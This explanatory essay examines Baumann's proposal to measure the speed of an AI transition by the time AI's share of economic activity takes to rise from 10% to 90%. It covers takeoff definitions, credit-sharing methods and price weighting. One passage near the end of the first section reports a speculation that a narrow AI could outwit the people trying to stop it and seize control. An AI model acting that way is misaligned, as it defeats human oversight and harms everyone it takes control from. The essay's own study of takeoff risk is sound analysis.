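# Measuring the speed of an AI transition by AI's share of economic activity

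## The proposal and the problem it was meant to solve

Transition duration is a proposed measure of how fast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world. The AI share is the fraction of a year's economic activity that AI systems perform, and the transition duration is the time this share takes to rise from a chosen start to a chosen end, by default from 10% to 90%. Tobias Baumann proposed the measure in a blog post, *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, which his website dates 28 March 2018. Baumann writes about how to reduce future suffering, and the post also ran on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with the same concern. He supposed that most of the post's ideas had already appeared somewhere. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a later catalogue of rival definitions, lists the proposal as a separate entry. "Takeoff" is the older name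 for the transition from weak to very powerful AI, and writers who use it call a quick transition "hard" or "fast" and a drawn-out one "soft" or "slow".

### Why speed matters as well as the date

AI forecasters usually distinguish between timelines, which give the date at which AI will reach some milestone, and takeoff forecasts, which give the speed of what happens around and after it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in April 2026 that it planned to update both every quarter. One of its forecasters had just moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The date alone does not show whether the rest of the economy will follow in one year or in thirty.

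Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people now disagree more about how fast AI will transform the world than about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) will arrive. A decade ago, Cotra says, people disagreed about whether AGI was a century away or perhaps only twenty years. Today even people who doubt that AI threatens humanity often expect AGI within five or ten years. To compare views on speed, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The "fast" view is that vastly superhuman AI follows within months and soon produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. The "slow" view is that the world becomes unrecognisable over a matter of years. Many sceptics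 expect research to speed up only somewhat, or not at all.

Policy depends on which side is right. A six-month lead in AI would give a country a modest advantage if the sceptics are right, but could let it dictate terms to everyone else if six months is enough for centuries of progress in weapons. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades or longer would give governments time to react and developers time to test each stronger system before the next. Baumann (2017), in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, argued that a hard takeoff might put people "out of the loop" so quickly that only technical work done beforehand could shape the result, whereas a soft one would probably attract a great deal of money and talent to safety work without special effort.

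### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Measuring the speed of an AI transition requires a start point and an end point. The best-known pair comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asks how long the takeoff from human-level general machine intelligence to radical superintelligence will take. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group that worked through the book that year, summarises the answers he considered. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but could not exclude a slow one.

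Behind the question is a picture of intelligence as a single rising curve. It passes human level, then a "crossover" after which the AI itself supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it, then the combined ability of human civilisation, and finally "strong superintelligence". Bostrom's model of the slope is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

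Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines apply to making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. This all assumes that intelligence has a level, so that an observer could tell when the system passes the human level.

Baumann doubts there will be such a moment. "Human-level" here means able to do any intellectual task a person can, but machines have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. In 2018 programs already beat every human at chess and Go but tended to lack common sense. AI systems may also differ from people in speed, reliability and how easy they are to copy.

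Suppose a capable person scores 100 in each of four skills, and an AI scores 10,000 in arithmetic, 300 in chess, 90 in translation and 20 in common sense. The AI is not yet human-level because it falls short in translation and common sense. By the time its developers raise its common sense to 100, it scores 400 in translation and 600 in chess. When it first qualifies as human-level, it is therefore already far better than people at the other three skills. Baumann concludes that human-level AI, defined this way, marks the end of the transition to powerful AI and is a poor choice for marking its beginning.

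The point predates Baumann's post. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run future of AI, quotes the same reading group's warning that the first machine to match people in every skill will be much better than people in many of them. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* gives the example of arithmetic, at which any "human-level" AI built now would be superhuman from the start.

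The objection holds only if abilities stay uneven. Baumann says explicitly that strong convergence between human and machine intelligence would remove the problem. The objection's strength also depends on the choice of end point. Bostrom's strong superintelligence far exceeds the combined intellectual resources of all living people, and a system can outdo any individual in most fields while falling well short of what billions of people achieve jointly through laboratories, firms and states. A real interval could therefore remain after the human-level mark, so calling that mark "the end" goes somewhat too far. The objection to the starting point is harder to answer. An interval that starts only when the last human advantage disappears leaves out the years in which systems that are brilliant at some jobs and useless at others spread through offices and factories. Those years matter to anyone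 who wants to know how long a society has to adjust.

People also disagree about what the terms in the older definition mean. Cotra calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery, and observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely to have a milder version of it in mind. A milder definition puts AGI earlier, which makes the remaining time to superintelligence look longer. Two people who expect exactly the same events could therefore report takeoffs of two years and ten years. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord complains more broadly that each forecaster uses such words differently, which makes their dates hard to compare.

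### The share of the economy as a yardstick

Baumann's replacement drops the comparison with a human mind. He suggests looking at the fraction of global economic activity that one can attribute to autonomous AI systems, and using reference points of the form "AI systems contribute X% of the global economy". The length of the transition is then the time from, say, 10% to 90%. If T(p) is the year in which the AI share reaches p, then

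transition duration = T(90%) − T(10%)

If, for example, AI's share of economic activity reached 10% in 2035, 50% in 2045 and 90% in 2050, the transition duration would be 15 years. Baumann also suggests comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% to see whether the change is speeding up. In this example, the first takes ten years and the second takes five. He says the 50% point, here 2045, could also serve as a definition of "human-level" AI, though he admits this would be nonstandard usage.

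Measuring AI's share of economic activity avoids the problem of uneven abilities, because a skill counts only through the work that AI does with it. A program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else adds almost nothing to the AI share. Baumann thinks the measure fits what people mean by "powerful" or "transformative" AI, which is AI that can displace people in a large range of economically vital tasks. Baumann acknowledges in a footnote that AI might also gain its share by doing new things that people cannot do profitably.

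He defines the measure loosely. Time can be measured in calendar years, economic growth or political change, and if AI could do much more than people let it do, he would use its potential share instead. He also considers the fraction of resources that AI controls, but includes it in the same number for simplicity. Combining the two is somewhat questionable, because an AI could do all the work of a company while its human owners keep the profits and all the decision-making power.

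AI Impacts (2014) had considered a related idea, calling a machine human-level when it is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman abilities and some gaps, but did not adopt it. It noted that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman. Any measure based on economic value has to exclude such machines. Baumann does this by leaving out ordinary software and automation and counting only systems that make autonomous decisions "in some relevant sense", a phrase that still needs to be defined.

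### Measuring "the global economy"

The post does not name a statistic for the global economy. The natural candidate is gross world product, which takes two steps to build.

The proposal begins with value added, which is the value of what a producer makes minus the value of the inputs it bought. Suppose a farmer buys no inputs and sells wheat to a baker for $40, and the baker turns it into bread that sells for $100. Total sales are $140, but that counts the wheat twice, once as wheat and once as part of the bread. The farmer's value added is $40 and the baker's is $60, so the total is $100, the price of the bread. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added by all producers in a country in a year. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDPs.

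Now suppose an AI system does all of the baking and none of the farming, and is credited with all of the bakery's value added. The AI share of this small economy is $60 out of $100, or 60%. Using sales instead would give $100 out of $140, or about 71%, even though AI did the same work. If the only other country in the world has a GDP of $300, of which AI accounts for $30, the AI share of gross world product is $90 out of $400, or 22.5%. A simple average of the two national shares, 35%, would be wrong because the second economy is three times as large.

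### One dominant AI or many

Baumann wanted reference points that would not presuppose any particular kind of AI. Two pictures of the future have dominated the discussion. In the first, a single system or project accounts for almost all of AI's impact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a version in which one intelligence improves until the rest of the world can no longer control it. In the second, many AI systems with many users gradually take over activity, and together they resemble an economy more than an agent. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on the subject, compares AI to an input such as electricity.

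AI can spread gradually and still transform the world quickly. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out, Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make world output double within months. He rejects only the idea that one project would leave all others behind. How concentrated AI is and how fast it transforms the world are separate matters, so a good measure of speed should not assume a particular degree of concentration. The older definition, based on when a machine reaches human level, is hard to apply in a world of thousands of specialised systems, where there may be no single machine worth testing.

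In 2017, Baumann leaned towards the distributed picture. He expected AI to become superhuman gradually, in one domain after another, and he questioned the notion of a general intelligence. He described his position as close to that of Brian Tomasik, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* has a section headed "AI: More like the economy than like robots?". Baumann held this view loosely because many experts disagreed, and he thought an agent-like superintelligence would probably emerge in the end even if economy-like AI came first. A measure based on economic shares suits someone with these expectations, but Baumann wrote in 2018 that the definition "makes sense in many possible AI scenarios", whether one imagines powerful AI as a localised entity or as a distributed process.

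### Three questions to ask of the measure

Baumann concedes that in complex, intertwined systems it may be hard to separate one actor's contribution from another's, but trusts that people can do so reasonably well by intuition. Intuition may be enough to tell an AI share of 1% from one of 50%. Measuring a transition's duration requires more precision, because it depends on the dates when the share crosses two thresholds. If the AI share is rising by one point a year as it nears 10%, an error of five points in the estimate moves the start of the transition by five years.

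The length of a transition may not mean the same thing in both scenarios. A five-year transition might consist of millions of firms handing work to AI systems from competing suppliers, or of one project absorbing the world's industries, and the arithmetic could be identical. Baumann's claim holds up only if an observer can also learn the same kind of thing from the five years in each case, for instance how long people have to notice what is happening and respond.

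A reader who commented under the original posting of *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* liked the precision of the measure but doubted its relevance. The reader argued that driving, factory work and serving in a grocery shop may need nothing like general intelligence, and that perhaps 90% of what people do in today's economy is of that kind. AI could then pass Baumann's end point without posing any threat to human survival. In the 2014 reading group, when one participant proposed measuring productivity instead of intelligence, another replied that professional sport has a large economic impact but is hardly a measure of intellectual achievement. That objection does little to weaken Baumann's proposal, which was meant to measure the speed of a transformation rather than the intelligence of the machines. The doubt about relevance is more serious, and AI could also become a threat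 well before the measure registers a transition. Another member of the group imagined an AI without general intelligence that excels in one critical area, such as warfare or financial trading, and can outwit the people who try to stop it. Such a system could take control while the AI share was still far below 10%.

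## Deciding which activity counts as performed by AI

Calculating AI's share requires deciding which systems count as AI and how much credit they get for work they do with people. Baumann counts only systems that decide autonomously, excluding ordinary software and automation, but he gives no test of autonomy. He leaves the division of credit to intuition.

### What makes a decision autonomous

European lawmakers had to draw a similar line because much of the EU's AI Act depends on what counts as an "AI system". Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system must have some independence from human involvement and must infer how to produce its output instead of only executing rules that people wrote. A system passes the independence test even if a person supplies the input, as long as nobody specified the output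 exactly. The inference test is stricter, and the Commission excludes standard spreadsheets, database queries, forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature, and chess programs that search through moves with a ready-made scoring formula.

The Commission also treats many years of established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects that the length of use should be irrelevant. This objection is even stronger for a measure that may run over decades. Suppose AI performs 20% of economic activity in 2035, and by 2045 statisticians have reclassified the systems that do half of that work as familiar technology. The AI share would fall by ten percentage points even though those systems still did the same work.

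*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a finer scale of independence. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, an approver only clears certain risky steps, and an observer can only watch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the same levels.

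For Baumann's purpose, an observer has to require both autonomy and something like the Commission's inference criterion, because autonomy alone would not exclude ordinary automation. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can use only a calculator may still be highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. A thermostat would also rate as highly autonomous on such a scale.

### Five test cases

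A spreadsheet does not count as AI under the rule, because a person chose every formula. The rule classifies systems by how they work, not by how much labour they save, so even a spreadsheet that replaced a roomful of clerks would not count.

A recommendation engine qualifies as AI, but its decisions are limited. The Commission says that a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically. A streaming service's engine automatically arranges the home page, but the viewer chooses the film, and other people made it. Therefore only the selection of films for the home page can count as performed by AI.

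Whether a coding agent's work counts as performed by AI depends on how people use the agent. If it suggests the next line while a programmer plans and writes the program, the programmer is an operator in Feng and colleagues' sense. If it writes and tests whole features and asks for permission only before risky changes, the programmer is an approver. The same model can power both products, so the observer has to check how the work is divided as well as which model is used.

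Having a body does not affect whether a robot counts as AI. A welding arm that repeats a fixed path is ordinary automation, while an arm that learned to grasp objects by trial and error is AI under the Commission's guidelines. The car industry's standard levels of driving automation offer a way to decide who is performing a task. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on these levels, a person using features at levels 0 to 2 is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At levels 3 to 5 the person is not driving, even in the driver's seat, although at level 3 they must take over when prompted. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the levels, excludes features that only warn of hazards because they do none of the driving.

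The hardest case is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. Baumann mentions that it might speed up the world but does not say whether it counts as AI. An emulation would pass any test of autonomy, yet it might be closer to a person who has moved into a computer than to an AI system. This choice could affect the measured AI share more than any other. Suppose AI performs $30 of a $100 economy and emulations then add another $100 of output. The AI share rises to 65% if emulations count as AI and falls to 15% if they do not. It is better to report the output of emulations separately.

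### How a loose rule puts the start in the past

Machines were taking over human work long before AI. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that the main benefit of automation has been to replace slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines on a growing share of tasks. If all work taken over by machines counts as performed by AI, the transition began long ago.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, sets capital's share of output at 35%, a standard value in growth models. Capital here includes buildings as well as machines, and economists have found its share fairly stable over the long run. By this rough calculation, a rule that credited capital with everything it earns would put the "machine share" far above 10% before anyone had built a computer. Two observers who agree that the share will reach 90% in 2050 could therefore report durations of 15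 years and 150 years, because one starts counting in 2035 and the other in 1900. Even a few percentage points of older software counted as AI could make the start date years too early.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows the shift of production from labour to capital, with AI counted as part of capital. This approach makes sense for detecting explosive growth, but it does not separate AI from other capital.

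### Performing work, owning it and controlling it

Official statistics are of limited help in deciding which activity counts as performed by AI, because they record who is responsible for production. The *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024), the international standard for calculating GDP, defines production as an activity under the "responsibility, control and management" of an institutional unit, such as a company, a government body or a household. An AI system is not an institutional unit. The United Nations' draft chapter on digitalisation, *Chapter 22*, groups AI with software, which is an asset that producers own. Read literally, these definitions would treat a bakery staffed entirely by AI as a company using its software, and AI's share of economic activity would always be zero.

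The planned changes to the national accounts will not fix this. Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* describes a new line for AI within computer software. That line will show how much companies invest in AI, which may be very different from how much work the AI does.

To measure the AI share, an observer therefore has to ignore ownership and count activity by who did the work. Control of resources, which Baumann included in the same number, is different from both owning an activity and performing it. Suppose an AI fund manager invests $1 billion and earns $10 million a year in fees. It controls $1 billion of capital but performs at most $10 million of economic activity a year. Adding the two would make the AI share in this example a hundred times too large, mostly by including activity that people carry out in the companies the fund owns.

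### Dividing joint output

In the early years of a transition, humans and AI systems will probably do most work together. Suppose a lawyer working alone produces 100 units of legal services a month, an AI system working alone produces 20, and the two together produce 200. How much of the 200 did the AI produce?

The natural way to measure the AI's contribution is by how much output would be lost without it. Without the AI, output falls from 200 to 100, a loss of 100. Without the lawyer, output falls from 200 to 20, a loss of 180. The two losses add up to 280, more than the 200 that the lawyer and the AI produced, because the method counts the benefit of working together once for the lawyer and again for the AI.

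The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. It gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. If the AI starts and the lawyer joins, the AI contributes 20 and the lawyer 180. If the lawyer starts and the AI joins, the lawyer contributes 100 and the AI 100. The averages are 60 for the AI and 140 for the lawyer, which add up to 200. Writing V for the output of whoever is working, the AI's credit is

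½ × [V(AI) + V(both) − V(lawyer)] = ½ × [20 + 200 − 100] = 60

Equivalently, the two would make 120 separately and gain 80 by working together, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of that gain.

*SHAPE* (2022), a paper that applies the Shapley value to machine learning, lists four properties that no other method combines. The shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, and a party's share for two jobs together is the sum of its shares for each. The last property is convenient for a measure that has to add up millions of jobs.

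Other ways of counting use data that is easier to find, but they can give very different results for the same work. Suppose a lawyer's month consists of ten kinds of task, and the AI does six of them. The AI runs for 10 hours while the lawyer works for 90. The client pays $200, of which $10 pays for the AI and the rest goes to the lawyer. The AI's share is then 60% by kinds of task, 10% by hours and 5% by spending.

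| Method | AI's part | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $10 of $200 | 5% |
| Hours | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Shapley value | 60 of 200 units | 30% |
| Loss without the AI | 100 of 200 units | 50% |
| Tasks | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A count of tasks depends on how finely someone has divided the work. Splitting "legal research" into five kinds of search would raise the AI's share without changing anything the AI does. Counting hours gives a faster AI a smaller share. If it did the same work in 5 hours, its share would drop to about 5%. Payments are the easiest to find in a company's accounts, but they fall when AI becomes cheaper, even if it does more.

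### Where the Shapley value goes wrong

Calculating the Shapley value requires an estimate of what people would produce without AI, and "without AI" can mean several things, as Netflix's recommender illustrates. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, reported that it influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours that members streamed. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewers' choices to data on two million users and simulated replacing the recommender with simpler methods. In the simulations, viewing fell by 16% with random suggestions, 12% with a popularity ranking, and 4% with a machine-learning method that Netflix had used about a decade earlier.

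The 12% figure is the most useful of these for estimating an AI share because it compares AI with a popularity ranking, the best substitute on the list that is not itself AI. Such a ranking needs only counting and sorting. The 4% figure compares new AI with old AI, and the 80% figure includes many hours that people would have watched anyway. The 12% figure still measures lost viewing rather than lost value added.

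The result also depends on who counts as a party. *AME* (2026), a proposal for sharing the revenue from generative AI, divides the credit for an image among the training pictures, the base model and the fine-tuning that adapts the model to a style. Suppose the lawyer's AI also consists of a base model and a fine-tuned layer, each useless without the other. Treating them as separate parties raises their combined credit from 60 to about 73, although the work is the same. Each extra party also doubles the number of possible combinations, from four with two parties (counting the empty one) to more than a billion with thirty. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which shares out credit among cooperating AI agents, calls the full calculation "computationally intractable" and uses an approximation.

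A more serious problem arises when the law requires a person's involvement. Suppose the AI improves until it can do all of the drafting, and the two together produce 1,000 units. Courts still reject any document without a lawyer's signature, so the AI alone produces nothing usable. Its Shapley credit is ½ × [0 + 1,000 − 100] = 450, or 45%, even though the lawyer only signs. The AI's credit cannot exceed half as long as V(AI) is zero. Under this measure, an economy that required a human signature on everything would never reach an AI share of 90%, even if people did nothing but sign.

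### Whether intuition is good enough

Baumann's trust in intuition is reasonable in extreme cases. People can tell without game theory that AI drives a driverless taxi, and that a person wrote a letter in which a program corrected one comma. People also often divide the credit for joint work, as when partners in a firm share its profits. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (2024) repeats an earlier claim that attributions based on the Shapley value fit human intuition well. But that claim is about which inputs drove an AI model's prediction, so it is weak evidence about work in offices and factories.

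Intuition is a poor guide to how much credit AI should get for work it does together with people. When a lawyer uses AI, someone who asks what would be lost without each party will credit the AI with 50% of the work and the lawyer with 90%, and may find both figures convincing even though they total more than 100%. Someone who looks at the invoice will credit the AI with 5%. This matters most near the start of the transition, when AI's share is around 10%, because much of what AI does then may consist of helping people, and reasonable people differ by a factor of ten on how much of that work to credit to AI.

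### Tools and agents in RAND's two scenarios

Sytsma's RAND report shows how much depends on the role that people give to AI. It models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions, which begin with the same output, capital, population and technology. In "Tool World", AI only helps people, mainly by making human researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can also work and do research on their own. The difference appears in the quantity of labour:

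- Tool World: labour = human workers
- Agent World: labour = human workers + ω × AI agents

Here ω (omega) is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, which Sytsma varies between 1 and 10. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045 the average Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large.

If only autonomous work counts, the AI share in Tool World is always zero, because the model has no AI workers there. Yet AI tools make that economy about 3% larger by 2045 than it would be without AI. In Agent World, the AI share depends on the number of agents. With 100 million human workers and 50 million agents, each doing the work of four people, AI supplies 200 million of the 300 million units of labour, or two-thirds.

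Labour earns only 65% of output in this model, so AI's labour accounts for about 43% of GDP. Even if agents did all the work, their share would be 65%, because the rest goes to buildings and other capital, so an AI share based on labour income alone could never reach 90%. To avoid this ceiling, the observer has to credit the contribution of ordinary equipment to whoever uses it, just as people say that a baker, not the oven, made the bread. AI's share in the example is then two-thirds.

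Part of the gap between the scenarios may reflect weaker AI in Tool World, which Sytsma describes as a world where AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace workers fully. Feng and colleagues hold the technology fixed. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, helping a user to understand the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, and the user comments. Most of the work moves from the user to the agent without any change in technology. Two countries with identical models could therefore have very different AI shares if one required people to direct every step and the other did not.

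### A counting rule

The following rule deals with most of these problems.

1. Count a system as AI if it works out how to do a task from data, experience or encoded knowledge, and does at least part of the task without a person directing each step. Once a kind of system qualifies, keep counting it.
2. Divide each producer's value added between two parties, the people who work there and all of its AI systems together. Credit buildings, machines and ordinary software to whichever party uses them, and ignore who owns the AI or gets paid for it.
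3. Credit the people if they direct the work and AI only assists. Credit the AI if people only watch or approve risky steps. In between, use the Shapley value, and let the people have the best available methods that are not AI when estimating what they could do alone.
4. Add up the AI's credits and divide by total value added. Report brain emulations separately.

Suppose an economy consists of three firms that together add $1,000 of value. A law firm adds $200, with lawyers and AI collaborating in the same proportions as before, so $60 counts as performed by AI. A software company adds $300, and its engineers' only role is to approve risky changes, so all $300 counts. A retailer adds $500 and uses AI only for suggestions, so none of its value counts. AI's share of the economy is therefore $360 out of $1,000, or 36%.

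The rule has two known errors. It gives AI no credit for assistance, so it misses gains like those in Tool World and may date the start of the transition too late. It also makes AI's measured share jump when people go from being consultants to being approvers. If the software company's engineers were still consultants and the Shapley value gave the AI 45% of the company's output, the economy's AI share would be 19.5% instead of 36%. A gradual transition could therefore look sudden if a popular product stopped asking for advice. Publishing both figures would show how much this matters.

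Estimates of what people could do alone will also get worse over time. After ten years of working with AI, the lawyer may be out of practice and able to produce only 60 units without it. The AI's credit then rises from 60 to 80, although the two still produce 200 together in the same way. Keeping the original estimate of 100 would avoid this increase but overstate what the lawyer can still do alone.

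Finally, Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) lists definitions first among six difficulties in measuring AI, and warns that survey respondents may not understand highly technical definitions. A company can probably say whether its staff direct an AI system or only approve its work, but it may not know that the logistics software it rents contains AI. The rule will then count the AI's work as performed by people.

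## Choosing the prices and weights

The AI share is a fraction of the total value an economy produces, and adding up contracts, wheat and haircuts requires prices. Baumann does not say which year's prices to use. The choice matters because work usually becomes cheap after machines take it over. Two observers who agree about everything AI does in a given year can report AI shares of 90% and 0.14% if they use prices from different years.

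### Why machines' part of spending shrinks

Farming is the standard example. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that more than half of people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, but farm machinery is only a small part of today's economy. Food became cheap, but people did not want to eat ten times as much of it, so they spent the savings on other things.

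Suppose people buy 50 units of food and 50 haircuts at $1 each, so food is half of all spending. Machines then cut the price of food to 10 cents, and people eat twice as much. They now spend $10 on food and still spend $50 on haircuts. Food's share of spending has dropped from 50% to 17%, even though farms produce twice as much.

Sectors with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slower productivity growth, such as many services, expand. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, credit William Baumol with observing it in 1967 and suggest that automation may drive it.

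The same thing happened with computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The number of transistors on a chip grew 50 million-fold over roughly half a century. Someone who tracked only computers' share of income would conclude that their importance peaked around 2000.

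### Prices after the change or before it

OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". ParrotRobot objected that this definition leaves unclear how to measure a percentage of all work. Farm machines took over more than half of the work people once did in England, but nobody would say that these machines outperform people at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot therefore prefers to measure AI's share after the economy has adjusted. To count as AGI, AI would have to be able to do more than half of the work that is valuable at that point, and it would earn more than half of GDP.

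A commenter called robo disagreed and wanted to use today's values, from before the adjustment. Robo imagined someone in 1800 telephoning 2025 to ask how much of the economy is devoted to mechanised farming. The caller learns that the share is tiny, hears the same about top hats, and concludes that neither will matter much to humanity. Robo mainly worried about a future in which AI can do any remote job at almost no cost while human manual work remains valuable. AI's share after the adjustment could then be small even though AI had taken over every office job.

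ParrotRobot replied that people in such a world would not say AGI had arrived, because AI could not yet do most of what they did all day. With today's values, the term AGI could also cover ordinary growth, in which people gradually write more software over 50 years until it does half of today's tasks.

Prices from after the adjustment show how much of the economy's value still comes from people, which matters for wages and bargaining power. Values from before it show how much of the work that people used to do has passed to machines, which matters for anyone who has to find a new occupation. ParrotRobot's point about gradual software is a good objection to using robo's weights to test for AGI, but a weak one to using them to measure the transition duration. If software takes 50 years to absorb today's work, the measure gives a duration of about 50 years, which correctly indicates a gradual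 change.

### A model with two goods

A small model shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose people buy two goods, one made by AI and one made by humans. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch between them. If s is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of AI's output raises its relative quantity by about 2%. Conversely, AI can sell relatively more only at a lower relative price, which changes in proportion to the quantity ratio raised to the power −1/s. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on AI output to spending on human output changes in proportion to

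(AI quantity ÷ human quantity)^((s − 1)/s)

Suppose people initially spend $10 on AI output and $90 on human output, a ratio of 1 to 9. The quantity of AI output relative to human output then grows 81-fold. If s is 2, the exponent is ½, and the spending ratio is multiplied by the square root of 81, which is 9. The ratio becomes 1 to 1, so the AI share is 50%.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI's relative price | Spending ratio multiplied by | AI share of current spending |
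|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | unchanged | 81 | 90% |
| 2 | falls to 1/9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | falls to 1/81 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | falls to 1/6,561 | 1/81 | 0.14% |

The physical change is the same in every row. At the starting prices, AI's output would be worth $810 for every $90 of human output, so AI's share would be 90% whatever the elasticity.

The choice of prices also changes the transition duration. If AI's relative quantity doubles every year, AI's share at starting prices rises from 10% to 90% in a little over six years. At current prices with s equal to 2, the same rise requires the relative quantity to grow 6,561-fold, which takes almost 13 years. If s is 1 or less, AI's share of current spending never reaches 90%, however productive AI becomes.

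Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks that an economy needs. They base this on studies of capital and labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the value for tasks should be lower. At 0.3, the AI share in the example would fall to about 0.0004%.

Low values like these describe substitution between different kinds of work, such as farming and nursing. They would be far too low for substitution between people and machines within a single task, because a client who needs a contract translated may not care which does it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, while the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for each other. AI's share therefore rises while AI is replacing people at a task, and shrinks once that task is fully automated and keeps getting cheaper.

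On a podcast by the research institute Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell describes a similar hump in a new product's share of GDP. The share is tiny at first. As the product's price falls, people buy so much more that total spending on it grows. Eventually they have nearly all they want, and further price cuts reduce its share.

### How new tasks push the share back up

The model with two goods leaves out the fact that AI can move into new lines of work. Aghion and colleagues allow for this in a model where the economy needs many tasks, each done either by machines or by people. Let β (beta) be the fraction of tasks that machines do. Then

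machine spending ÷ human spending = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1/s) × (machine capacity ÷ human capacity)^((s − 1)/s)

When machines take on more tasks, the first factor rises and so does their share of spending. When machines become more plentiful, the second factor falls if s is below 1, because the price of their work drops faster than its quantity grows. Aghion and colleagues describe the outcome as a race between the two forces.

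Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and s is 0.5. AI does 10 of the tasks and people do 90, with one unit of output per task and a price of $1 per unit. AI's capacity then grows from 10 units to 810, while people's stays at 90. At first AI uses all its new capacity on its original 10 tasks. Later it spreads the same capacity over more tasks, and people concentrate on the ones that remain.

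| Stage | AI share at current prices | AI share at starting prices | AI share of original work | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 10 tasks | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 81 times the capacity, 10 tasks | 0.14% | 90% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Same capacity, 50 tasks | 10% | 90% | 50% | 3.2 |
| Same capacity, 75 tasks | 50% | 90% | 75% | 7.2 |
| Same capacity, 90 tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 9 |

The table contains three weightings. The share at current prices is AI's part of what people spend this year. The share at starting prices values this year's quantities at the starting year's prices. The share of original work doesn't use this year's quantities. It is the fraction of the starting year's work, weighted by its value in that year, that AI now does. Robo's proposal is closest to the share of original work, and Tom Davidson's takeoff forecast for Open Philanthropy also weights tasks by their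 economic value in 2020.

An 81-fold increase in AI's capacity makes this economy only about 11% richer if AI keeps doing only its ten tasks. Most of the gain comes when AI takes on tasks that were limiting total output. By the last row, the economy produces nine units of every task, so relative prices have returned to their starting values and all three weightings give the same result. AI would not expand further then, because giving it another task raises output only while machines have more capacity per task than people do.

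### Weak links

Economists call tasks of this kind weak links, because the scarcest of them limits total output. In their main simulation, Aghion and colleagues start with no automation and let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 5%, for instance, machines go from 10% to 90% of tasks in about 43 years. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, but their share of GDP levels off at about one third, so the transition never reaches 50% when measured by current spending.

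Whether the share rises, falls or levels off depends on how quickly machines take on new tasks compared with how quickly their work gets cheaper. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough to predict the outcome, but Jones and Tonetti have since estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If machines had kept improving but never taken on a new task after 1950, capital's share would by now have dropped to almost zero.

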